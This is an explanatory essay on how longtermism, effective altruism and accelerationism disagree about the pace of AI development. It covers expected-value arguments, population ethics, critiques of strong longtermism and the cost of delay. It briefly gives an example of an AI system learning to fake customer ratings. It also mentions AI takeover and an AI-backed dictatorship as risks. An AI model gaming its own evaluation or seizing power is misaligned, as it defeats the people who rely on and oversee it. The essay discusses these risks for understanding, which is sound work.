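# Longtermism and its disagreements with accelerationism about AI

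## What longtermism, effective altruism and accelerationism are

Longtermists hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The long term here means thousands or millions of years. Many longtermists believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cut that future short or spoil it, and they want companies and states to develop it cautiously. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, or want nobody to restrain it. Their reasons range from the hope of new medicines to the fear of China.

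Longtermism comes in a mild version, stated in the sentence above, and a strong one. Strong longtermists add that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Someone who holds only the mild view can give most of their money to malaria nets without contradicting that view.

### Basic terms

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It overlaps with longtermism, and outsiders often confuse the two. The movement began with global poverty, and many effective altruists still work on that, or on the suffering of farm animals, without being longtermists. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, describes effective altruists as people who generally believe in maximising humanity's long-term welfare, which is true of only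 part of the movement.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. If a company trains a system to please customers and the system learns to fake the customer ratings, that is a small, fixable alignment failure. The worry is that people might be unable to fix a similar failure in a superintelligence, because it would be better than they are at anything they tried.

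Most arguments on both sides use expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can pay for either a clinic that will certainly save 100 lives or a flood barrier that has a one in ten chance of saving 2,000. The clinic's expected value is 100 lives and the barrier's is 0.1 × 2,000, or 200 lives, so by this measure the town should build the barrier, although it will probably never save anyone. Longtermists apply the same reasoning to extinction, arguing that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but modest benefit.

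### Whether possible people count

How enormous the loss would be depends on who goes into the sum. The British philosopher Derek Parfit posed the problem in a form that longtermists still use. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Most people, Parfit believed, see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars very much greater. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion, so the survivors of the first war may have nearly the whole of human history ahead of them. After the second war there is no more history. (The comparison assumes that the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild.)

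Parfit expected two groups that otherwise agree on little to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness, but would mourn the loss of future achievements in science, art and progress towards a just world.

A sceptic can reply that the additional loss in the second war falls on people who will never exist, and that nobody can be deprived of anything by not being born. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) considers a third child whom Roberts could have had but never did, and who would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. On an impersonal view, possible people count morally, so the child's absence can be a loss even though no one suffers it. On a person-affecting view, an act matters only for its effects on people who exist or will exist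 anyway. The third child is not one of them, so nothing has gone wrong. I doubt that many parents of two feel they have done something bad by not having a third child, which supports the person-affecting view. But few people are indifferent to the end of humanity, which counts against it.

Person-affecting views also face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies change who is born. If a country adopts a risky energy policy and an accident kills many people centuries later, those victims would never have existed under the safer policy. So if their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them. Parfit was sure the policy was objectionable but admitted he had no principle that explained why. He later defended the impersonal view that, of two possible populations of the same size, it would be better if the one with the better lives existed, even though those people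 would have lost nothing by never existing.

### How the longtermist movement formed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned Parfit's closing remarks into a research programme. He published a paper on existential risks in 2002 and *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) a year later. In the second, he pointed out that each year's delay in settling the universe prevents a vast number of possible good lives, but concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

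In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Sandberg (2024) recounts its history as an insider in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute's early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. AI became its main focus more or less by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller.

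Effective altruism developed in the same city, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill drew its ideas together. An early paper of Ord's compared health programmes in poor countries and found such large differences in cost-effectiveness that a careless donor could easily lose 99 per cent of the good their money might have done. Parfit supported the movement late in life, and the EA Forum, its main discussion site, lists Ord among his disciples. The speech of his that the site quotes, however, is about the world's two billion poorest people. Concern for the far future spread gradually among effective altruists, in good part through contact with Bostrom's institute.

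For years these people called themselves "people interested in x-risk reduction" for lack of a better name. Ord and a colleague, Joe Carlsmith, started looking for one, and in October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism". His first definition was close to what is now called strong longtermism. He later used "longtermism" for the milder view, partly because he expected the wider public to find it attractive and to resist the stronger one. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) then introduced the ideas to general readers. *The Precipice* came out just before the first pandemic lockdowns, and a British prime minister quoted it at the United Nations.

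Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its AI governance team had already left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The Global Priorities Institute, which produced much of the academic literature on longtermism, opened at Oxford in 2018 and closed in July 2025. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had become Bostrom's most important funder, changed its name in November 2025 to Coefficient Giving (2025).

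80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences, were both part of a charity called Effective Ventures, which is winding down. 80,000 Hours now has its own boards (80,000 Hours, 2025). In 2025 the Centre's leaders and the head of the grant-maker EA Funds announced that their organisations would merge under the Centre's name and leave Effective Ventures together (Caleb, Zach and Oscar, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*). The movement had shrunk somewhat in 2023 and 2024. *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar) reports that the number of people taking part in the Centre's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent the following year.

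### The several things called accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" is older than the dispute over AI, and the people who have used it would not all see each other as allies. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised it in 2010 as a label for a strand of French philosophy. In 1972, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further with it, and they leaned towards the second.

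Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until 1998, took up that suggestion but dropped its left-wing purpose. Land describes capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society. In the 1990s, Land and a group of Warwick colleagues and students imagined it leading to a technological singularity, a point of runaway change at which AI surpasses humanity and eliminates it. They wrote excitedly about this outcome. Land later joined the "Dark Enlightenment", a reactionary movement whose members reject democracy and equality, and came to see both as slowing the process.

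Left-wing accelerationists drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same material. In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that the left should take over capitalism's technology and infrastructure, including the automation of work, and use them to move beyond capitalism. Their version plays little part in the current debate about AI.

The name of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a play on effective altruism. Four pseudonymous writers launched the movement in a newsletter in May 2022. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Adherents treat unrestricted technological growth, especially in AI, as good in itself or as the cure for human problems. They call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". The accelerationist philosopher Nick Land has expressed support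 for them, but their tone is more optimistic than his, and they want AI to serve conscious life and civilisation, whether human or machine.

The American "tech right" wants much the same policies as accelerationists, but for a more nationalistic reason. Texas Public Radio names David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the tech right's leading figures. They argue that regulation would slow American companies and let China overtake them. The two groups overlap, and Andreessen at one time put "e/acc" in a social media profile. Their aims can still differ, since someone who values technological growth for its own sake has no obvious reason to mind which country produces it.

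Some white supremacists also call themselves accelerationists, because they believe in using violence to hasten the collapse of society. Their doctrine is unrelated to the debate about AI.

### Two questions that divide people

Longtermism by itself implies nothing about how fast AI should advance. MacAskill intended the word to fit any factual view about how best to improve the long-run future. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, thinks faster economic and technological progress is one of the best ways. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has a reason to fear a technology that might kill them. To predict how fast someone thinks AI should advance, it helps to know whose interests they count and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

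Bostrom's conclusions depend heavily on whose interests count. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety should come before speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only existing people and often reaches the opposite conclusion. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People now alive are going to die anyway, and a superintelligence might cure them, so even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. Bostrom explains in a preface that the paper leaves out the impersonal perspective, which an all-things-considered verdict on the best timing would have to include, so the paper does not signal a change of mind about the far future.

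People who care about those alive today can still oppose speed. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position AI accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The objection is partly personal, since Haggstrom is 58 and thinks the race towards superintelligence seriously threatens the prospect of reaching 65. The two disagree about probabilities and timing, specifically whether rapid development is more likely to save people now alive or to kill people who had years left.

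| Whose argument | Interests counted | Danger of catastrophe from AI | Pace favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Present and future people | Serious | Cautious |
| Verdon | Conscious life, human or machine, far into the future | Negligible | As fast as possible |
| Andreessen | Chiefly people living now and soon | Overblown | Fast |
| Bostrom, in 2026 | Existing people only | Possibly high, often worth accepting | Often fast |
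| Haggstrom, on personal survival | People alive now | Serious | Cautious |

Some people in the political fight don't fit this scheme well, because catastrophe is not their main concern. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, wants AI development to slow down. According to Texas Public Radio, the populist right's worries include lost jobs, children's safety and the power of technology companies. In September 2026 Bannon appeared at a conference in Washington alongside the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, who wants an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

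## How longtermists justify their priorities

To get from the size of the future to a decision about money or a career, longtermists need an argument. The fullest one comes from MacAskill and a fellow philosopher, Hilary Greaves. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the strong view, and a later version of their paper is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited. Simplified, the argument runs:

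1. Future people count as much as people alive today.
2. There may be vastly many of them.
3. People today can predictably affect whether those future lives happen and how well they go.
4. Therefore effects on the far future outweigh all others in today's most important choices.

For longtermists, the far future begins about a century from now, and the important choices are how a society or donor should spend money that could go to any cause and which career someone should take up. Greaves and MacAskill accept that people can do a lot of good in the near future, but think the best far-future benefits are many times larger. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney call a view limited to such choices minimal. An expansive longtermism would base nearly every choice on its far-future effects, which the usual argument does not justify.

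### The calculation

Greaves and MacAskill use a benchmark from global health. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They know of no way to help people in the near future that is well supported by evidence and does much better.

Greaves and MacAskill next estimate how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives in each of 10,000 more centuries, there will be 10^14 future lives, or 100 trillion. Settling the solar system raises the figure to 10^27, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds raises it to 10^45. Large scenarios dominate the average even when they are improbable. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, and repeat every calculation with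 10^18 and 10^14 for readers who are sceptical about space settlement.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, although the median AI researcher in a survey they cite gave 5 per cent. They judge that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, which would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. At that rate, $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, that is worth 100 lives in expectation, and if 10^24 are at stake, it is worth a trillion.

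Their figures for the expected lives gained per $100 are:

| Spending | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI safety is the only cause that beats bednets in every column, but it has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit and what a search costs. For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists, and the 1 per cent figure is their own judgement. They made that estimate when the field was tiny and its only major foundation funder was spending under $30 million a year. Later funding usually achieves less per dollar than early funding. Greaves and MacAskill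 are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is then worth at least a hundred million (10^8) lives. Bostrom proposed that altruists follow a rule of thumb, "maxipok", and maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He meant it only as a guide to priorities, since there are other moral ends.

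### Counting future people equally

One way to deny that future people count equally is to discount their lives simply because they live later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount rate would defeat the longtermist argument. At 1 per cent a year, a death a thousand years from now counts about one twenty-thousandth as much as a death today. If the population stayed constant, all life after the next thousand years would count for less than two days of life at present.

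Nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, because pain is no less bad for happening later. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate. Longtermists can still discount for other reasons, such as the chance that future people will be richer or will never exist.

Person-affecting views are a more serious problem for longtermism. On these views, the 10^24 lives that extinction would prevent are no loss, and extinction is bad mainly because it kills those alive at the time. In a passage that Crooked Timber (2023) quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill acknowledges that population ethics is crucial for longtermism because it greatly affects how to evaluate the end of civilisation.

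The best reply is that some catastrophes would still leave a large future population. Suppose a dictator uses AI police to crush every rival and then hands power to a superintelligence with the same goals. Billions or trillions of people might live under that regime for as long as civilisation lasts. Preventing it would improve life for a large future population rather than create one. Greaves and MacAskill argue that most plausible theories, including many person-affecting ones, would count that as a benefit. This reply supports work on AI, but not the asteroid and pandemic rows of the table, whose huge numbers count people who would otherwise never exist. It applies to an AI takeover that kills everyone only if the AIs that fill the universe afterwards have lives that matter.

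The non-identity problem arises again here, because the people living under the dictator would be different individuals from those who would have lived in freedom. On a narrow person-affecting view, nobody is worse off as long as the lives in the dictatorship are worth living. Greaves and MacAskill respond by comparing the case to climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy changes which people are born. Someone who thinks governments owe future people a stable climate therefore can't dismiss the victims of an AI dictatorship on the grounds that they would not otherwise have existed. That seems right, but it shows only that the welfare of later generations matters, not that it would be bad if there were no later generations.

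### How long the future is likely to last

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024 under a shorter title), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that room for 10^16 future lives is not a reason to expect that many. Bostrom's calculation assumes that averting a catastrophe gains humanity a billion years, but humanity faces the danger again every century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to stay below about two in a million, but many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

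Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, works out the consequences using a simple model of Ord's. In the model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if r is 20 per cent and 999 centuries if r is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose a government can cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 per cent to 18 per cent, but can do nothing about later risks. Getting through the century is worth five centuries (this one and the expected four after it), so raising the chance of doing so by two percentage points is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. The same relative cut is worth a tenth of a century whatever the starting risk, because doubling the risk doubles the cut in percentage points but halves the value of getting through.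 If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher starting risk makes it less valuable. Many longtermists have stressed how dangerous the world is in order to show how much safety matters, but on this model greater danger can weaken their case.

Longtermists can avoid this problem by adopting the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. Suppose the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent. The whole future is then worth about 640 centuries instead of four. The same policy adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. If humanity does survive it, it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next, and after that it can expect another 999 centuries. The policy is worth about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries,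 160 times as much as before.

The hypothesis has to be true in a demanding form, as the values Thorstad gives for this policy show:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

A comparison in *High risk, low reward* makes the last column less surprising. Someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, with a long life to follow, should do almost anything to survive it. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, that person would almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

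Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that risk would fall because humanity would grow wiser as it grew more powerful, but neither explained how much wiser it would become, or how that would reduce risk a thousandfold. Thorstad tests one part of this hope, greater unity among nations. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people merged into a single world actor, the population it had reason to protect would grow only twentyfold. For China and India, which each hold more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. Some economists derive a time of perils from models of growth. The more promising argument for longtermists concerned with AI is that a well-aligned superintelligence, or a world authority equipped with one, could manage every later danger. Thorstad sets that argument aside as too large for one paper, but if it fails, so does this particular case for putting AI safety far above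 everything else.

Longtermists can answer that they needn't be confident in the hypothesis, because the best possibilities contribute most of the expected value. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the perils last two centuries and later risk is 0.01 per cent, that possibility alone makes the policy worth 16 centuries. Even a 1 per cent chance makes it worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times the value under constant risk. This is a strong reply, since it seems overconfident to be 99.9 per cent sure that no such future lies ahead. But it relies on giving weight to improbable but enormous prospects, which is what critics of fanaticism object to.

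If we add a constant risk of 20 per cent per century to Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI, and assume ten billion lives a century, surviving this century is worth about 50 billion lives. Spending $1 billion to cut the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 then saves 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100, which is still twice as many as bednets save. On these numbers, AI safety remains a sensible cause, but the far future no longer far outweighs everything else, and strong longtermism is false.

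Other causes are less cost-effective. A study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad added a constant 20 per cent total risk and assumed that the spending helps only this century, which raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

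Thorstad also doubts that future populations will be large. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been too low to replace the population for decades. If the worldwide average settles at 1.66, one projection Thorstad cites puts all future births at 20 to 30 billion, even with no existential risk. That is about one ten-thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. But demographers cannot reliably predict what families will want in the year 2500, and digital minds might multiply because they lack people's reasons for having small families. Thorstad grants the point about digital minds, and adds that it could lead longtermists to put the safety of digital populations ahead of that of human ones.

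### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

Greaves and MacAskill agree that most of what people do has no predictable effect after a few centuries, but they point to an exception. Some actions change whether the world enters what they call a persistent state, a condition that would last extremely long once it began. Extinction is one example, and rule by an immortal AI could be another. The effects of such an action last as long as the state does.

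The remaining objection is cluelessness, the worry that we cannot foresee the long-run effects of our actions. Driving to the shops, for example, delays other drivers by a few seconds, which changes when they get home and so which children they conceive. After some centuries, the trip may have changed which people exist, and one of them may be a tyrant. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the trip is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Donating to AI safety is different because the donor has some reason to expect the money to make AI safer.

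The objection is harder to answer when there are reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord and other longtermists oppose research on deflecting asteroids, which looked like the safest example in the table. A machine that can deflect an asteroid can also push one towards the Earth, and they think such misuse is a greater danger than a natural impact. AI safety research could also backfire, for instance by making AI systems reliable enough to sell sooner.

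People can also fail to think of the most important consideration. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. They reply that unknown options do not make the known ones bad. A donor who feels clueless can pay for research, or invest the money until someone knows more. To defeat the argument, a sceptic would have to be nearly certain that no worthwhile option exists now and that nobody will ever find one.

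Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, a person should consider a range of probabilities rather than assign a single one. If AI safety spending looks better than bednets at one end of the range and worse at the other, then on this view neither choice is better. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 of AI safety spending would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money spent on bednets, if there are 10^14 future lives, the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion prevents only 0.001 per cent of such catastrophes. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable. But a reasonable range might also include the possibility that the spending does harm, and that harm would be multiplied by the same astronomical number of lives. They acknowledge that cluelessness is one of the weakest points in their case. Thorstad adds that if the leading calculations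 left out three factors worth several orders of magnitude, they probably left out others that nobody has noticed.

### Very small probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Most people would save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires the gamble in every such case, however small the probability is.

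Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. Each gamble has a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before it and a far better prize. Each step seems sensible, but the series ends in a fanatical gamble, with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To be consistent, a person who refuses that gamble must refuse some step in the series, and so must hold that at that point no prize, however large, could make up for a minute drop in probability.

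Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities in their argument are not so small that acting on them is fanatical. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one in a million chance of death. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is ten times as high. They are less sure about individuals, because a $10,000 donation might change the risk by one in ten billion, far below the probabilities people normally act on.

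The helmet comparison covers only the small chance that the spending works. The estimate of the future's size depends on a second small probability. The figure of 10^18 lives assumes a one in a billion chance of settling the solar system and no chance of anything larger. Someone who ignores odds like that is left with an estimate of 10^14 lives, at which bednets are a better use of money than the pandemic and asteroid projects, and only AI spending is better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat strong longtermism, but they rank it among the most likely ways for the argument to fail.

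Even if longtermists are right about all the numbers, it doesn't follow that people ought to act on them, since many moral theories allow people to favour their families and forbid harming others for the greater good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high and the sacrifice is fairly small, as when choosing between charities, any plausible moral theory requires people to do what is nearly best. They say this could not justify atrocities, because prohibitions on killing are close to absolute and there is almost always another way to secure a similar long-term benefit.

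### A case that needs no longtermism

A government cannot easily ask voters to accept the longtermist argument for reducing existential risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument "overshoots" because it would lead governments to impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in that risk. They recommend the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for road safety and pollution, counting only the people alive today.

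"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, begins with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 per cent a decade. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, which would be more than half the world's population, since that will stay below nine billion until 2035. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

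Suppose a government values preventing one death at $10 million. A programme that lowered each American's risk of dying over a decade from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent would prevent 34,000 expected deaths among 340 million people. The government should be willing to pay up to $340 billion for it, even if it cares nothing for later generations or foreigners.

This cost-benefit justification avoids population ethics, fanaticism and most of the worry about cluelessness. A higher risk strengthens it, because there are more deaths to prevent among people alive today, but weakens the longtermist case if the risk is constant over time, because the future is shorter. The cost-benefit case fails, however, if the estimated risk is low. If the true risk is a thousand times smaller than Ord thinks, the deaths a programme could prevent shrink in proportion, whereas a longtermist could still multiply what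 remains by 10^24.

Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They discuss an exception for projects that do little for people alive now, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. They think governments should fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. Their claim is plausible for vaccines and better laboratory safety, but less obviously true of slowing down AI, because a delay also postpones any benefits of AI to people alive now.

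### From survival to a better future

Longtermists used to concentrate on survival, though their definitions of existential catastrophe always covered more than extinction. In 2013 Bostrom listed four classes of existential catastrophe, including "flawed realisation", in which humanity becomes technologically mature but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. MacAskill has since made the quality of the future a central concern. In 2025 Forethought, the research organisation where he works, published *Better Futures*, a series of essays in which he argues that longtermists have neglected how good the future will be if humanity survives.

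The reasoning starts with the expected value of the future, which is the probability that humanity survives times the value of the future if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation will on average achieve only 10 per cent of the best possible value. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving civilisation as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

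The argument depends mostly on the 10 per cent figure, which readers who expect a free and rich civilisation to turn out fairly well will not accept. MacAskill defends a low figure by arguing that a civilisation could lose most of its possible value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. Even if he is right, people may not be able to do much about this larger problem. The cluelessness objection seems to apply at least as strongly to persuading future civilisations to hold the right values as to preventing a pandemic. MacAskill's proposals have since become more concrete, and most concern AI. Forethought's list of his 2026 articles includes pieces on the character that developers should give AI systems and on practical projects to prepare for advanced AI.

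The change of emphasis also raises the question of what makes a future good. Many longtermists have relied on the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes a replacement. In Forethought's summary of the draft, MacAskill explains that the total view is fanatical and implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any utopia, some enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

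The Cosmos Institute's critical essay *Optimization and its Discontents* describes the idea as a map of every possible kind of experience, with joy in one region and awe in another. Each life lights up the part of the map that matches it. The first lives of a given kind brighten their region a great deal, and later ones add less and less until the region reaches its maximum. Ten billion people with nearly identical happy lives would therefore be worth much less than ten billion whose happiness took many different forms. An endless supply of barely worthwhile lives can fill only its own dim region, so it cannot outweigh a utopia. Because the map has a fixed size, total value has a ceiling, and a tiny chance of a gigantic population can no longer outweigh a guaranteed utopia.

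The ceiling would also undo the multiplication in the standard longtermist argument, because 10^24 lives would no longer have to be ten billion times as valuable as 10^14. Longtermists could keep their priorities only if humanity has so far realized a small share of the possible kinds of good experience. The view also has strange implications. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter pointed out that once other people have saturated a certain kind of bliss, taking it away from someone makes the world no worse. The world could then be better if a great many people exchanged perfect lives for barely tolerable ones so that one person could enjoy a tiny pleasure of a new kind. MacAskill calls the draft a first stab.

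## Whether future generations gain from faster or slower AI

Future people seem to benefit from rapid progress. If technology leads to a large and happy civilisation, every year of delay postpones it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated how many potential lives are lost to delay, but argued that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed.

### The cost of delay

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation surrounds each star with computers that perform 10^42 operations a second, and runs simulated people on them. If one human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, each star can support 10^25 people and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each person lives for a hundred years, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about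 3 × 10^9 seconds, so this is about 3 × 10^28 lives lost for each second of delay, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Bostrom also repeats the calculation without simulated people, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Numbers like these seem to call for the greatest possible haste. But galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could delay settlement by years or decades at most. Suppose a settled civilisation would last a billion years. A delay of ten million years would cost it 1 per cent of that time. Raising the chance that humanity gets there at all by one percentage point would gain 1 per cent of the whole. So a percentage point of existential risk is worth ten million years of delay, and more if the civilisation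 would last longer than a billion years. (Many longtermists now use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

Delay also reduces how much of the universe future generations could reach, because expansion carries some galaxies permanently out of range each year. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts this loss at about one part in five billion a year. Travellers who left now at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. On Ord's figure, a ten-year pause in AI would shrink the reachable universe by two billionths. The pause would make up for that loss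 if it lowered existential risk by 0.0000002 percentage points.

That comparison relies on a very long future. If existential risk stayed at 20 per cent a century for ever, as in the pessimistic version of Thorstad's model, humanity could expect only about five centuries, counting this one. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then justify about five years of delay, so a ten-year pause would have to lower it by about two points. That is no longer a trivial reduction, though many longtermists think a well-run pause could achieve it.

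Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges Bostrom's ranking on different grounds. An exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. If their value varies by degrees, it also matters which values and institutions become permanent during the coming century. A slower pace might then help by giving more people a say in those values, or do harm by helping a bad regime catch up.

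Bostrom's arithmetic therefore supports whichever pace gives humanity the better chance of a good future, but it doesn't show which pace that is. An accelerationist can accept all his numbers and still argue that moving fast is safer.

### When earlier progress has lasting value

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord considers what future generations would gain from earlier progress alone, before any question of safety. He graphs the value of human life at each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If a burst of effort permanently put science, wealth and morals a year ahead of where they would have been, the whole curve would move one year to the left.

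Whether the area grows depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end date is fixed, for example because the Sun burns out, people skip a year at today's level and get an extra year at the final level. The gain is approximately

(value per year at the end − value per year now) × years advanced.

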